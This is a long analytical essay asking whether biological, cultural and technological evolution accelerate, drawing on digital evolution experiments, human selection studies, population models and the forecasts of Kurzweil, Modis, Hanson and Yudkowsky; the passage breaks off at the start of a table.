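Computer programs can evolve for more generations than bacteria, and researchers can record every ancestor. In the early 1990s the American ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, and set no goal beyond survival. Parasites with 45 instructions soon evolved and used other programs' instructions to copy themselves. Then programs evolved that resisted or exploited the parasites. Some non-parasitic programs shrank to 22 instructions and copied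 themselves much faster. After this early burst, interesting new forms became scarce, and there is a limit to how short a self-copying program can be.

Avida, the system Kumawat and colleagues used to study evolvability, also lets researchers reward programs for solving logical tasks. In 2003 Lenski and colleagues reported that the ability to solve the hardest of nine tasks evolved in 23 of 50 runs when they also rewarded simpler tasks, but in none of 50 other runs when they rewarded only the hardest. Complex abilities can thus build on simpler ones, as Kurzweil's first step requires.

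But the fitness gains in that study can't show whether evolution naturally accelerates. The researchers doubled a program's energy for the easiest tasks and multiplied it by 32 for the hardest. These rewards alone would have made fitness rise in ever larger steps as the programs evolved to perform harder tasks.

Wiser (2015) compared Avida with Lenski's bacteria in a doctoral thesis. Fitness followed the same kind of power law in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments. Since Avida's organisms are programs with no DNA, proteins or metabolism, the slowdown can't depend entirely on the details of bacterial biology. It may be a common feature of populations that adapt to fixed conditions.

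### Tests for endless innovation

A population can keep innovating without its fitness rising faster, so researchers have also looked for other measures. In 1998 the philosopher Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a test that works for both fossils and computer models. They first choose a component to follow, such as a gene or a family of species. Each one gets a counter that goes up by one for every unit of time it exists. They then calculate three quantities:

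- diversity, the number of components present
- average activity, the sum of their counters divided by diversity
- new activity, which measures how much of the total comes from components that have recently lasted longer than chance would explain

Researchers estimate the effect of chance in a computer model by running a "neutral shadow" alongside it. Births and deaths happen at the same times in the shadow as in the model, but which individuals reproduce and die is random. A component that lasts much longer in the model than any in the shadow has probably persisted because it is useful.

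| Type of evolution | New activity | Diversity and average activity |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | neither keeps growing |
| Bounded | continues | neither keeps growing |
| Unbounded | continues | at least one keeps growing |

Bedau and colleagues classified evolution as unbounded in the fossil record of animal families but not in the two computer models they tested. The fossil result depends on a continued rise in diversity, which better sampling of younger rocks exaggerates. Some computer models have since met the criteria for unbounded evolution. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a simulated world of creatures controlled by evolving neural networks, had done so.

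A world can pass this test without accelerating. If it gained one new species every thousand steps and never lost any, its diversity would grow without limit at a constant pace. A finite run also can't prove that growth would never stop.

Both problems affect *Simulating macroevolutionary trends and open-ended evolution with a novel mechanistic multi-level approach* (Latorre, Brun-Usan and Fernández-Lázaro, 2025). Its simulation includes more of what the bacterial flasks lack: populations compete, exchange genes within species, split into new species and spread across regions whose conditions change. Genomes can grow when genes duplicate. Each run begins with a single species and lasts up to five million steps.

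Life died out early in about half of the runs. Latorre and colleagues analysed 1,000 runs in which it survived. In most of these, the number of species rose in bursts, but interactions between species and a shortage of niches slowed its growth. In about 4% of the surviving runs, or about 2% of all runs, the number kept rising to the end in a pattern that resembled exponential growth.

The simulation measured the number of species, not how fast each one adapted, so even these rare cases are not evidence that selection became more effective. Latorre and colleagues don't yet know what made them different. They suggest that some genomes may have produced useful variants more readily, or that the species may have interacted in an unusual way. They also note that growth may slow later as niches fill, so some of these cases may only have been further from a limit on the number of species.

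## Did human evolution and culture speed up?

Lenski's bacteria may adapt ever more slowly partly because the conditions in their flasks never change. Human conditions have changed a great deal over the last 50,000 years, as people spread into deserts and the Arctic, took up farming and moved into cities, and the population grew from perhaps a few million to more than 8 billion. If evolution has accelerated in any species, we should expect to see it in humans.

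### A hundredfold claim

*Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), by the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues, makes the best-known claim that human genetic adaptation has sped up. They looked for traces of recent selection at 3.9 million places where human genomes vary. A new mutation arises on one chromosome, next to the variants already there, and recombination separates them only gradually. If many people carry a variant together with a long stretch of its original neighbours, it probably spread quickly because it was useful. The length of the stretch gives a rough estimate of the variant's age.

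In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks reports more than 3,000 such variants in a West African sample, 2,800 in a European one and 2,300 in an East Asian one. Many arose around 10,000 years ago, and far fewer arose 40,000 or 80,000 years ago.

These ages don't show acceleration by themselves. Older useful variants have had time to reach everyone, and the method then no longer detects them. Hawks and colleagues therefore worked out what would follow if the recent rate had always applied:

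1. The data imply about one new adaptive change every two years.
2. Humans and chimpanzees have had a combined 12 million years to change since their lineages separated.
3. They should therefore differ by about 6 million adaptive changes.
4. In fact their proteins differ at only about 40,000 positions, and selection may have caused only a third of those differences.

Allowing for adaptive changes outside proteins, Hawks concludes that the recent rate of adaptive evolution is about 100 times the long-term rate. Genetic diversity also contradicts a constant rate. When a variant spreads to everyone, it removes variation from the DNA around it, so if adaptation had always been as fast as it was recently, people would have less than a tenth of the diversity they do.

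Hawks and colleagues give two causes for the acceleration. The human population had grown more than a hundredfold, and when useful mutations are rare, a population a hundred times as large produces a hundred times as many of them. New diets, diseases and climates also made more mutations useful.

### What a scan of living people can detect

*Accelerated Human Evolution in past 40,000 years* (Bownds, 2008) reports the geneticist David Reich's objection that the test loses power for both older and more recent events, so the overall picture might be wrong. The scan covered only variants at frequencies between 22% and 78%. The table uses the logistic formula to show when a variant is in that range, assuming it starts as one copy in 20,000 and a generation lasts 25 years.

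| Advantage per generation | Years to reach 22% | Years to reach 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21,600 | 27,900 |
| 2% | 10,800 | 14,000 |
| 5% | 4,300 | 5,600 |
| 10% | 2,200 | 2,800 |

The scan could detect variants that arose 12,000 years ago if they had an advantage of about 2%, but it could detect those that arose 5,000 years ago only if they had an advantage of about 5%, which fewer mutations do. Hawks and colleagues had to estimate how many variants the scan missed, using a model of how common mutations of each strength are. The table also shows that few people can yet carry most of the useful mutations from the population growth of the last few thousand years, so the larger supply of mutations has so far done little to change the average person.

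The statistical method has weaknesses too. *Detecting positive selection from genome scans of linkage disequilibrium* (Huff, Harpending and Rogers, 2010) tested three methods on simulated populations, and another method performed substantially better than the one used for the 2007 result. Henry Harpending co-wrote both papers.

A more basic problem is that the hundredfold figure compares variants that recently began to spread with variants that finished spreading over millions of years. If useful variants often lose their advantage before they finish spreading, the recent rate will look higher at any time of measurement, even if evolution had not sped up. DNA comparisons over short time spans give inflated rates for a similar reason.

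### Watching selection in ancient DNA

With DNA from skeletons, researchers can follow a variant's frequency through time instead of inferring it from living people. Reich's group found 12 selected variants this way in 2015, and by 2024 the most found in any single study was 21. In 2026, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, by Akbari, Perry and colleagues, including Reich, reported 479.

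The researchers analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 living people. Migration can make a variant more common without any selection, so they used each person's genetic similarity to all the others to predict how common a variant should be. They then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. The median advantage or disadvantage of the selected variants was 0.86%. On the study's scale, an advantage of that size would raise a variant's frequency from 10% to about 33% in 10,000 years and to 98% in 40,000.

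This is puzzling because only a handful of variants are universal in some populations and absent from others. There would be many if selection had been as common and steady tens of thousands of years ago.

Selection may have become more intense as ways of life changed, which would support Hawks. But it may also have changed direction too often for variants to spread to everyone, which could explain the data without acceleration. Akbari and colleagues find evidence of both. Selection on traits related to immunity and metabolism was significantly stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. They also find a change of direction in a variant of the immune gene *TYK2*, whose frequency rose from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%.

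In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks writes that the new results confirm the 2007 model. Akbari and colleagues project at least 3,800 selected variants, which Hawks equates to about a sixth of protein-coding genes, close to the 2007 estimate of one in seven. But the 2007 estimate was about new mutations over 40,000 years, while the new one covers 10,000 years and includes many old variants that became useful. Hawks also says he couldn't be sure that the 2007 figure was right to within an order of magnitude.

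The figure of 3,800 is uncertain. The study selected 7,689 candidates using a threshold at which about half should be false, and 3,800 is half of that total. Zimmer (2026) reports in The New York Times that the geneticist Graham Coop finds the evidence for these additional variants weaker, and that the geneticist Sasha Gusev thinks the findings "still require a leap of faith". The study also estimates that steady selection in one direction caused only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency.

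Some changes involve many genes. Variants that predict high body fat today became rarer, which lowered predicted body fat by about one standard deviation over 10,000 years, or roughly 0.003 haldanes. A similar shift in variants linked today with years of schooling happened mostly more than 2,000 years ago and then faded. Nobody knows what trait selection was acting on in societies without schools. Iain Mathieson, who led the 2015 study, told Zimmer he was less convinced by results of this kind.

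Selection did not strengthen everywhere, either. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) reports 31 signals of selection in DNA from 7,244 people across five world regions. In Europe, selection for digesting milk as an adult was strong until about 100 generations ago and then weakened. In East Asia, selection on *ADH1B*, a gene involved in breaking down alcohol, became stronger between 150 and 100 generations ago. Selection on *FADS1*, which helps the body make fatty acids from a plant-based diet, stayed about the same in Europe but strengthened in East Asia.

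*The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps amid admixture* describes the hypothesis that mixing between populations has obscured the traces of earlier selection, which would make the recent past look more exceptional than it was. Selection on some human traits very probably strengthened after farming began, but the size of any overall speed-up is unknown, and the hundredfold figure remains poorly supported.

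### Larger populations or new conditions?

Population growth speeds up adaptation most when adaptation has to wait for new mutations. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* concludes that human adaptation often doesn't have to wait, because selection can act on variants that already exist. Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, reply that the methods behind such claims produce extremely high rates of false positives. Ancient DNA nevertheless gives some support to selection on existing variants, since Akbari and colleagues estimate that at most a third of their signals of selection fit new mutations that have been useful ever since they arose.

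Comparisons between regions suggest that changed conditions caused the genetic speed-up. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues found 40 signals of selection in 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia. Selection there was highly correlated with selection in the west, and they attribute this similarity to parallel shifts to food production. Selection for digesting milk in adulthood occurred only where people kept dairy animals. Culture created these conditions, so the genetic speed-up probably followed a cultural one.

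### Artefacts measured in darwins

Artefacts, like teeth, have lengths and widths, so researchers can measure how fast both evolve in the same units. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates for objects such as stone points, pots, clay pipes and longhouses, mostly from North America, with 503 rates for animals, excluding laboratory populations and those disturbed by humans.

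The cultural rates averaged 4,709 darwins and the biological ones 3,187. Because both fell as the interval grew longer, Perreault fitted a separate line to each and compared the two rates over equal intervals. The middle row of the table is calculated from these lines.

| Interval | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animals | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
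| 100 years | 15% | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% | 5.7 |

Culture changes faster than biological evolution, and the gap widens over longer intervals. The fastest biological rates over short intervals come from animals that live for only months. When Perreault measured change per generation instead, counting a human generation as 20 years, culture was faster over every interval.

This doesn't mean that culture accelerates. The slope of the cultural line is −0.6, so change grows as about t⁰·⁴, more slowly than in a random walk. Doubling the interval adds only about 32% to the change in artefacts and about 15% to the change in animals.

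Perreault also found that cultural rates are lower for older artefacts, by 44% for each tenfold increase in age. But archaeologists usually date older objects less finely, and intervals 2.6 times as long would be enough to produce that difference. The apparent acceleration of material culture may therefore be partly an effect of rate-time scaling.

The comparison could be biased in either direction. Perreault used only artefacts from people who seemed to have stayed in the same place, because a sudden change of style may mean that newcomers arrived. This probably excluded some of the fastest cultural changes. Stone points and pots may also change at different rates from laws, languages or science.

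### Why modern culture can look slow

In 2020 Ben Lambert and colleagues compared how fast traits changed in pop songs, novels, medical papers and cars with how fast traits changed in animal populations. They found that many of the cultural traits changed at rates similar to those of the animal traits. Much of the cultural change showed signs of forces that held a trait near some value or pushed it in one direction, as selection does in animals.

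The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lambert and colleagues studied change over years and decades, and Perreault's lines are fairly close together over such intervals, with artefacts changing only about 2.4 times as fast as animals over ten years. Individual rates typically differ from the lines by a factor of about four, so the choice of songs or species can easily hide a 2.4-fold difference. The animals may also have evolved unusually fast, since biologists tend to follow populations they expect to change.

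Culture can also resist change. Perreault notes that Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years, and that people often conform to a group's customs or punish those who don't. Pop songs have to please listeners who are used to other pop songs. A car's engine can improve quickly while its shape changes slowly, so similar rates of change in form don't imply similar rates of improvement.

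### How cultural inheritance differs

Genes pass mainly from parents to children, whereas people can learn from anyone. If everyone who knows a technique teaches it to one new person a year, the number of people who know it doubles annually and goes from one to a million in 20 years. In the table above, a gene variant with a 5% advantage takes about 4,300 years to reach a frequency of 22%.

People can also direct their search. Mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, but an inventor can reject many bad ideas before trying them. Suppose one change in a thousand is useful. If the inventor rejects 99% of the useless ones in advance and keeps all the useful ones, about 9% of the changes tried will work.

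Writing stores information outside bodies. A gene is lost when its last carrier dies without passing it on, but people can still learn from a book that has gone unread for years. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900.

Ideas also combine across lineages far more freely than genes do. The printing press, for example, brought together movable metal type, oil-based ink and a screw press like those used for wine. This free mixing makes combinatorial growth more plausible for culture than for most life.

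Each of these differences can make culture faster than genetic evolution, but a lasting acceleration needs feedback.

### More people, more ideas

More people can produce more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this feedback in 1993. A simplified version, with N as the population and A as the level of technology, takes four steps:

1. Everyone is equally likely to have an idea that improves technology by a given percentage. Technology then grows as dA/dt = gNA, where g is a constant.
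2. Population rises until it reaches the limit of the food supply, which is proportional to technology, so N = cA.
3. Combining the two gives dN/dt = gN².
4. This is hyperbolic growth, with the solution N = 1/(g(t* − t)), which becomes infinite at date t*.

The first step is crucial because it assumes that one person's idea can benefit everybody. A larger deer population needs more food, but no deer discovers how to raise the yield of every deer's pasture.

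Population growth can still be hyperbolic if progress gets harder as technology improves. If technology A grows according to dA/dt = gNA^(1−β), where N is population, then dN/dt is proportional to N^(2−β). Growth is hyperbolic as long as β is below 1, and exponential when β equals 1.

Bellina and colleagues derive dN/dt ∝ N² from the number of possible pairs in a population, since reproduction takes two people. This explanation is weaker because a town with twice as many people has about four times as many possible couples but only about twice as many births.

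Kremer tested the theory on regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out. This pattern fits the theory that larger regions held more people and so produced more ideas. However, there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

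### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population since the year 1. With the rounded constants that Bellina and colleagues give, the formula is

N = 215 billion / (2026 − t)

where t is the calendar year. It implies that population grows by 1% a year when there are 2.15 billion people, and by 2% when there are 4.3 billion. The table compares it with historical estimates and, from 1960 on, United Nations figures.

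| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.17–0.40 |
| 1000 | 0.21 | 0.25–0.35 |
| 1500 | 0.41 | 0.43–0.54 |
| 1800 | 0.95 | 0.81–1.13 |
| 1900 | 1.7 | 1.6–1.8 |
| 1960 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 36 | 7.9 |

The hyperbola fits well from 1500 to 1975 but less well for the year 1, for which the estimates are also very uncertain. It is much better evidence of acceleration than the milestone lists, because the quantity being estimated doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what is important.

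The formula then failed as population growth slowed. Growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1%, whereas the formula gives 3.8% for 2000 and 17% for 2020. In 1975 the formula still gave almost the right population, although growth had been slowing for about a decade. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

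Population growth slowed because families became smaller as incomes rose and fewer children died, not because food ran out. The average number of births per woman fell from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two. Better technology no longer led to more people, so the second step of Kremer's argument failed. More people may still produce more ideas, but that alone doesn't create a feedback between population and technology.

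### An old trend or a new mechanism?

If human acceleration continued a general trend in biology, other species should have sped up independently of us. But the clearest recent cases of acceleration are in species that people changed, such as domesticated animals and plants, or insects that evolve resistance to pesticides. Chimpanzees, which are as far removed from our common ancestor as we are, show no comparable acceleration. In Ivory Coast they were cracking nuts with stones 4,300 years ago, much as they do today.

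The feedback between people and ideas also has no close biological counterpart. Bacteria exchange useful genes, but an animal's useful mutation can at first benefit only its own descendants, and it takes many generations to spread. A human discovery can, within a few years, raise the food supply of people unrelated to the discoverer. If Kremer is right, population growth accelerated because of this feedback, not because natural selection had been getting faster for billions of years.

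It is hard to date when the new mechanism began because hyperbolic growth is very slow at first. In von Foerster's formula, a population of one million takes about 107,500 years to double. People made stone handaxes for more than a million years with only modest changes. The feedback may have been absent, or there may have been too few people for it to matter.

Cultural learning on this scale depended on biological evolution, because it needs large brains, and the growth in brain size accelerated in the human lineage. But brains reached modern size by about 300,000 years ago, and the fastest cultural and population growth came long afterwards, without any further increase in brain size. Kurzweil's single curve from cells to computers therefore joins processes with different causes. The best-measured hyperbola among them covers only the last few thousand years and has already ended.

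## Does technology inherit a trend from biological evolution?

A single curve from cells to computers would let forecasters use four billion years of evidence to predict the next few decades. Their argument has four parts:

1. Evolutionary processes accelerate.
2. Life has accelerated for billions of years.
3. Technology is an evolutionary process that continues the one life began.
4. Technology will therefore keep accelerating.

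Kurzweil accepted all four in 2001. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years, and that the 21st century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

### What the premises need

If the first premise covers every evolutionary process, Lenski's bacteria are a counterexample, because their fitness increases more and more slowly. A weaker version might say that evolution accelerates under certain conditions. Its defenders would have to name those conditions and show that technology meets them.

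The second premise is the main evidence for the first, so it needs a measure by which life has sped up. Even if such a measure existed, life on Earth would be only one case. The only other large case available is technology, whose future is what the inference is meant to predict.

The third premise is true in the sense that evolved brains invented technology. But the conclusion also requires that whatever made evolution speed up is at work in technology, and will continue to be.

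Suppose that life did accelerate. The inference can still fail in several ways.

An argument that extends a trend from biology to technology may change what it measures. On Sharov's line, for instance, the size of functional genomes doubles every 340 million years, which predicts growth of 0.00002% over a century. Computing power per dollar doubles in less than two years, around 200 million times as fast. Joining the two trends requires explaining why the growth rate rose so much, and the genome trend does not provide a reason.

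The causes may also differ. If animals evolved faster because oxygen built up in the sea, this gives no reason to expect faster computers.

Nobody can tell when a trend will end without knowing its cause. The hyperbola for world population fitted well until 1975 and failed within a few decades. Demographers at least had Kremer's theory, in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so they knew which link to watch. A curve drawn through a list of milestones doesn't identify any causal links.

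### Kurzweil's reply: one paradigm after another

The best defence of the law is the history of computing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century, which used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each time one technology neared its limits, another took over. The doubling time fell from three years (1910–1950) to two (1950–1966) and to one by 2001. Kurzweil can therefore agree with critics that exponential growth in any one technology ends, and still expect new technologies to continue the trend.

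In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil states the law more narrowly, as the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He traces the trend back to the 1880s and reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005. He also repeats his 1999 prediction that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it must converse like a human. Many critics thought this timetable far too optimistic, but it looks much more reasonable now.

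The narrower law doesn't depend on biological evolution, though. If each chip helps engineers design the next, that is a reason to expect progress in chips whether or not biological evolution accelerated.

The new figures also count against the law's most ambitious claim, that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. An 11,200-fold gain in 18 years means a doubling every 16 months, the figure the book gives. In 2001 he had put the doubling time at a year, which would have produced a 262,000-fold gain even if it had never shortened. The blog post *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise finds that computing per dollar in 2023 was two orders of magnitude below his projection. These comparisons are rough because the older and newer data series aren't identical, but they fit a fairly steady rate of exponential growth better than a rising one.

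Kurzweil also writes in the book that evolution added about one cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, whereas digital computing doubles every 16 months. By this description, brain volume grew linearly while computing grows exponentially, which looks like a change of mechanism rather than a continuation of the same trend.

He would probably answer that this is what he means by a new paradigm. The book divides history into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of humans with AI, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Each epoch uses the previous epoch's information processing to create the next. Technology may well have come about this way, but one process can give rise to another without passing on a tendency to speed up.

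Modis (2012) rejects the appeal to successive paradigms altogether in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He argues that every natural exponential is the start of an S-curve (a logistic curve), and that successive small S-curves trace a larger one that also levels off. By the time an exponential and an S-curve differ by 15%, the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling and can rise only about sevenfold more. He says products replace one another most slowly in the middle of the large curve and faster toward its end, so faster replacement could be a sign that the large curve is nearing its ceiling.

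His own examples show how hard it is to locate a ceiling in advance:

- He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise at most eightfold from the level of about 2012. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion. Apple's M1 Max, which combines processor and graphics, had 57 billion in 2021, about 18 times as many.
- He expected successive versions of Windows to have ever shorter lives. Windows 10 lasted more than six years before Microsoft released its successor, longer than any version before it.
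- He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population, at least for a decade or so. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's people were online.

But new paradigms don't always arrive on time. Airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s, although jets quickly replaced propellers and engineers built a supersonic successor. Whether a technology has another paradigm ahead of it depends on that technology, and we can't infer it from the pace of evolution.

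### Modis's forecasts as a test

Modis has also made dated forecasts from his milestone list, which is rare in this debate. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, numbered 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet and assigned each an amount of complexity based on the time until the next one. He then fitted an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve to these amounts. The dates below come from his 2012 chapter.

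| Milestone after the internet (1995) | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit is exponential in the number of the milestone, and this makes it much more extreme than it sounds. Each wait is 47% as long as the one before. In the 2002 version the first wait is 13.4 years, so all future waits together add up to

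13.4 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 25 years

and the milestones become infinitely frequent around 2020. Against calendar time this is a hyperbola, like the one Korotayev fitted to the same list with an end date of 2029.

The data up to 2000 were not enough to choose between the two curves. Modis gave the logistic fit a confidence level of 70% and the exponential fit 30%, neither low enough to reject. He preferred the logistic curve, and inferred from its symmetry and its peak around 1990 that the universe is roughly halfway through its life. But the bend in the curve depends on a few dates since the Renaissance, which is very little evidence for a claim about the universe.

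Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, reports that the milestones an exponential fit predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 did not occur. He took this as confirmation that there is no need to expect a Singularity, and suggested that the milestone a logistic fit predicted for around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In 2025 Modis counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, 28 years after the internet milestone. The exponential fit had predicted a gap of 13 years and the logistic fit 38. His new fit puts the next milestone at 2050–2052. The earlier logistic fit had put it at 2078, so one milestone occurring sooner than that fit predicted moved the forecast by more than 25 years.

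The conclusion about the exponential depends on the judgement that nothing else since 1995 belongs on the list of milestones. Kurzweil's 2024 book cites smartphones and a computer's victory at Go as signs of continued acceleration. The table shows the effect of adding them. For comparison, the internet came about 45 years after the previous milestone.

| Milestones counted after 1995 | Waits in years | Apparent trend |
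|---|---|---|
| None | at least 31 so far | compatible with a slowdown |
| AI (2023) | 28 | moderate acceleration |
| Smartphones (2008), AI (2023) | 13, 15 | a sharp speed-up, then a steady pace |
| Smartphones (2008), Go (2016), AI (2023) | 13, 8, 7 | continuing acceleration |

Very few people chose the recent entries. In 2002 Modis added his own list partly because, of the other twelve, only Carl Sagan's covered the 20th century. Three of the four main lists in the 2025 paper come from the 2002 study, so they can't include an event from 2023. ChatGPT supplied the 25 milestones in the fourth, which Modis checked and edited. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists AI, big data and social media together as the latest milestone, though in 2012 Modis had used Facebook as his example of something that only contemporaries would think important.

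Even with Modis's choices, the list doesn't rule out a milder acceleration. The last four waits between milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. If the rate of milestones grows exponentially over calendar time, on a curve through the first and last of these waits, the next milestone is due around 2046, only about five years before the date from the logistic fit. In the 2026 paper, Modis calls it an open question whether the acceleration will continue.

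His forecast of a slowdown has the same weakness as Kurzweil's forecast of a speed-up. Both extend a pattern in a list of chosen events, so anyone who rejects the lists as evidence cannot rely on either forecast.

### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as a few long eras of steady exponential growth with jumps between them. For humans, he measures growth by world product, the market value of everything people produce, using 54 estimates that go back two million years. For animals, he uses the size of the largest brain.

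| Era | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold |

To join two eras, Hanson combines an old exponential x and a new one y in the formula

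output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is large, output follows whichever is bigger and the switch is abrupt. When *a* is close to zero, the switch is very gradual. The fitted value is 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. It is 0.094 for the switch to industry, which helped farmers as well as replacing them. That gradual switch explains the odd date of 2020 for industry.

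Hanson starts with animals but doesn't claim that their evolution accelerated, because in his model the growth rate stays constant within an era. He suggests that a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If another jump resembles the earlier ones, the economy will then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of another version of the paper gives the doubling time more loosely, in days.

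The timing is much less certain. If the present era lasts for as many doublings as an earlier one, Hanson's preferred model puts the next jump in 1976 or 1996, both already past. A simpler version, a sum of four exponentials, gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

Biology contributes little to the forecast. Hanson says that brain growth isn't directly comparable with the later eras and includes it as a reference. Without it, the two remaining jumps still imply a doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, though two jumps are an even smaller sample than three. The biological trend is also doubtful. Hanson derives the 34-million-year doubling time from Russell's estimates that the largest animal's mass doubled every 70 million years and relative brain size every 50 million. But Payne and colleagues found that maximum body size rose mostly in an early burst and slowly after that.

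The economic evidence has its own problems. Hanson's simpler model has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, but it also has more adjustable constants. For most of the past, researchers estimate world product from population by assuming that people lived near subsistence. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post on the same theory, calls the data for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

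Other writers see a smooth acceleration in similar figures. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, describes an economy that has, on average, doubled faster as it grew. *Hyperbolic growth*, another blog post, lists the doubling times of world output since the year 0. They fall from 1,000 years to 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and finally 15 years, for the doubling that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that had already taken longer when the post appeared. The intermediate values of 200, 100 and 40 years fit a smooth curve, but they also fit Hanson's gradual switch from farming to industry.

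Recent growth has been slower than both accounts predict. A hyperbola requires doubling times to keep shrinking. Hanson's preferred formula implies that output should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century, but it took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. This doesn't rule out another jump in the growth rate, since Hanson expects jumps to come after long periods of steady growth. He suggests looking for one in some small part of the economy that is already growing at the new rate.

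### Yudkowsky and the human brain

Yudkowsky's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) does not depend on a trend across the history of life. He asks how much a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the process stalls. If improvements stay within reach, each one can help the mind find the next, leading to what he calls an intelligence explosion.

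Yudkowsky draws one of his main pieces of evidence from human evolution. Natural selection is a slow search that does not become more efficient as brains improve. If higher intelligence were exponentially harder to reach, each step in the human lineage should have taken far longer than the one before. Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. *Homo erectus* appeared about 1.1 million years after the *Australopithecus* of three million years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appeared about 1.6 million years after that.

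A machine that redesigns itself can use each improvement to help make the next, an advantage natural selection lacked. Yudkowsky therefore expects such a machine to improve faster than brains did, provided the returns on further improvement don't collapse above the human level.

His argument would survive if most lineages had slowed down for a billion years. It has different weak points:

- Selection for intelligence may have grown stronger, for example because clever rivals made cleverness more valuable. Brains could then have kept growing even though improvements were getting harder.
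- Much of the difference between humans and other apes comes from accumulated culture. A person raised without language or teaching would show far less of it, so the gain from a better brain alone may be smaller than it looks.
- Brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence, and it has not risen in the last 300,000 years.
- The human lineage is the one that produced people who study the question. Other lineages may have met steeper obstacles.

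Culture is the most serious of these for a forecast about a single machine, but it matters less for a large population of machines that share what they learn. The argument is best taken as evidence that nothing between an ape's intelligence and a human's was prohibitively hard to find, and it can't show what lies above that range.

### Why technology may accelerate anyway

The conclusion of the inheritance argument may be true even if the argument fails. A better way to test that conclusion is to measure technology's pace and the effort that each advance requires.

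Advances tend to require more effort over time. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that a "complexity brake" slows science because deeper understanding takes ever more specialized knowledge. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replied that judging this would require more comparable measures of what researchers accomplish. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provided some. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

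Computing continued to grow exponentially because companies did more and more research. This is the second feedback in Kurzweil's law, in which success attracts resources, but here the extra resources only kept the growth rate from falling.

The equation for Kremer's theory shows what could change, with research effort R in place of population:

dA/dt = kRA^(1−β)

Here k is a constant, and a higher β means that advances get harder more quickly. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, chips went through roughly 21 doublings while the research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 15% more researchers than the last, which makes β about 0.2. There are then three simple cases:

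| Research effort | Equation | Growth of the technology |
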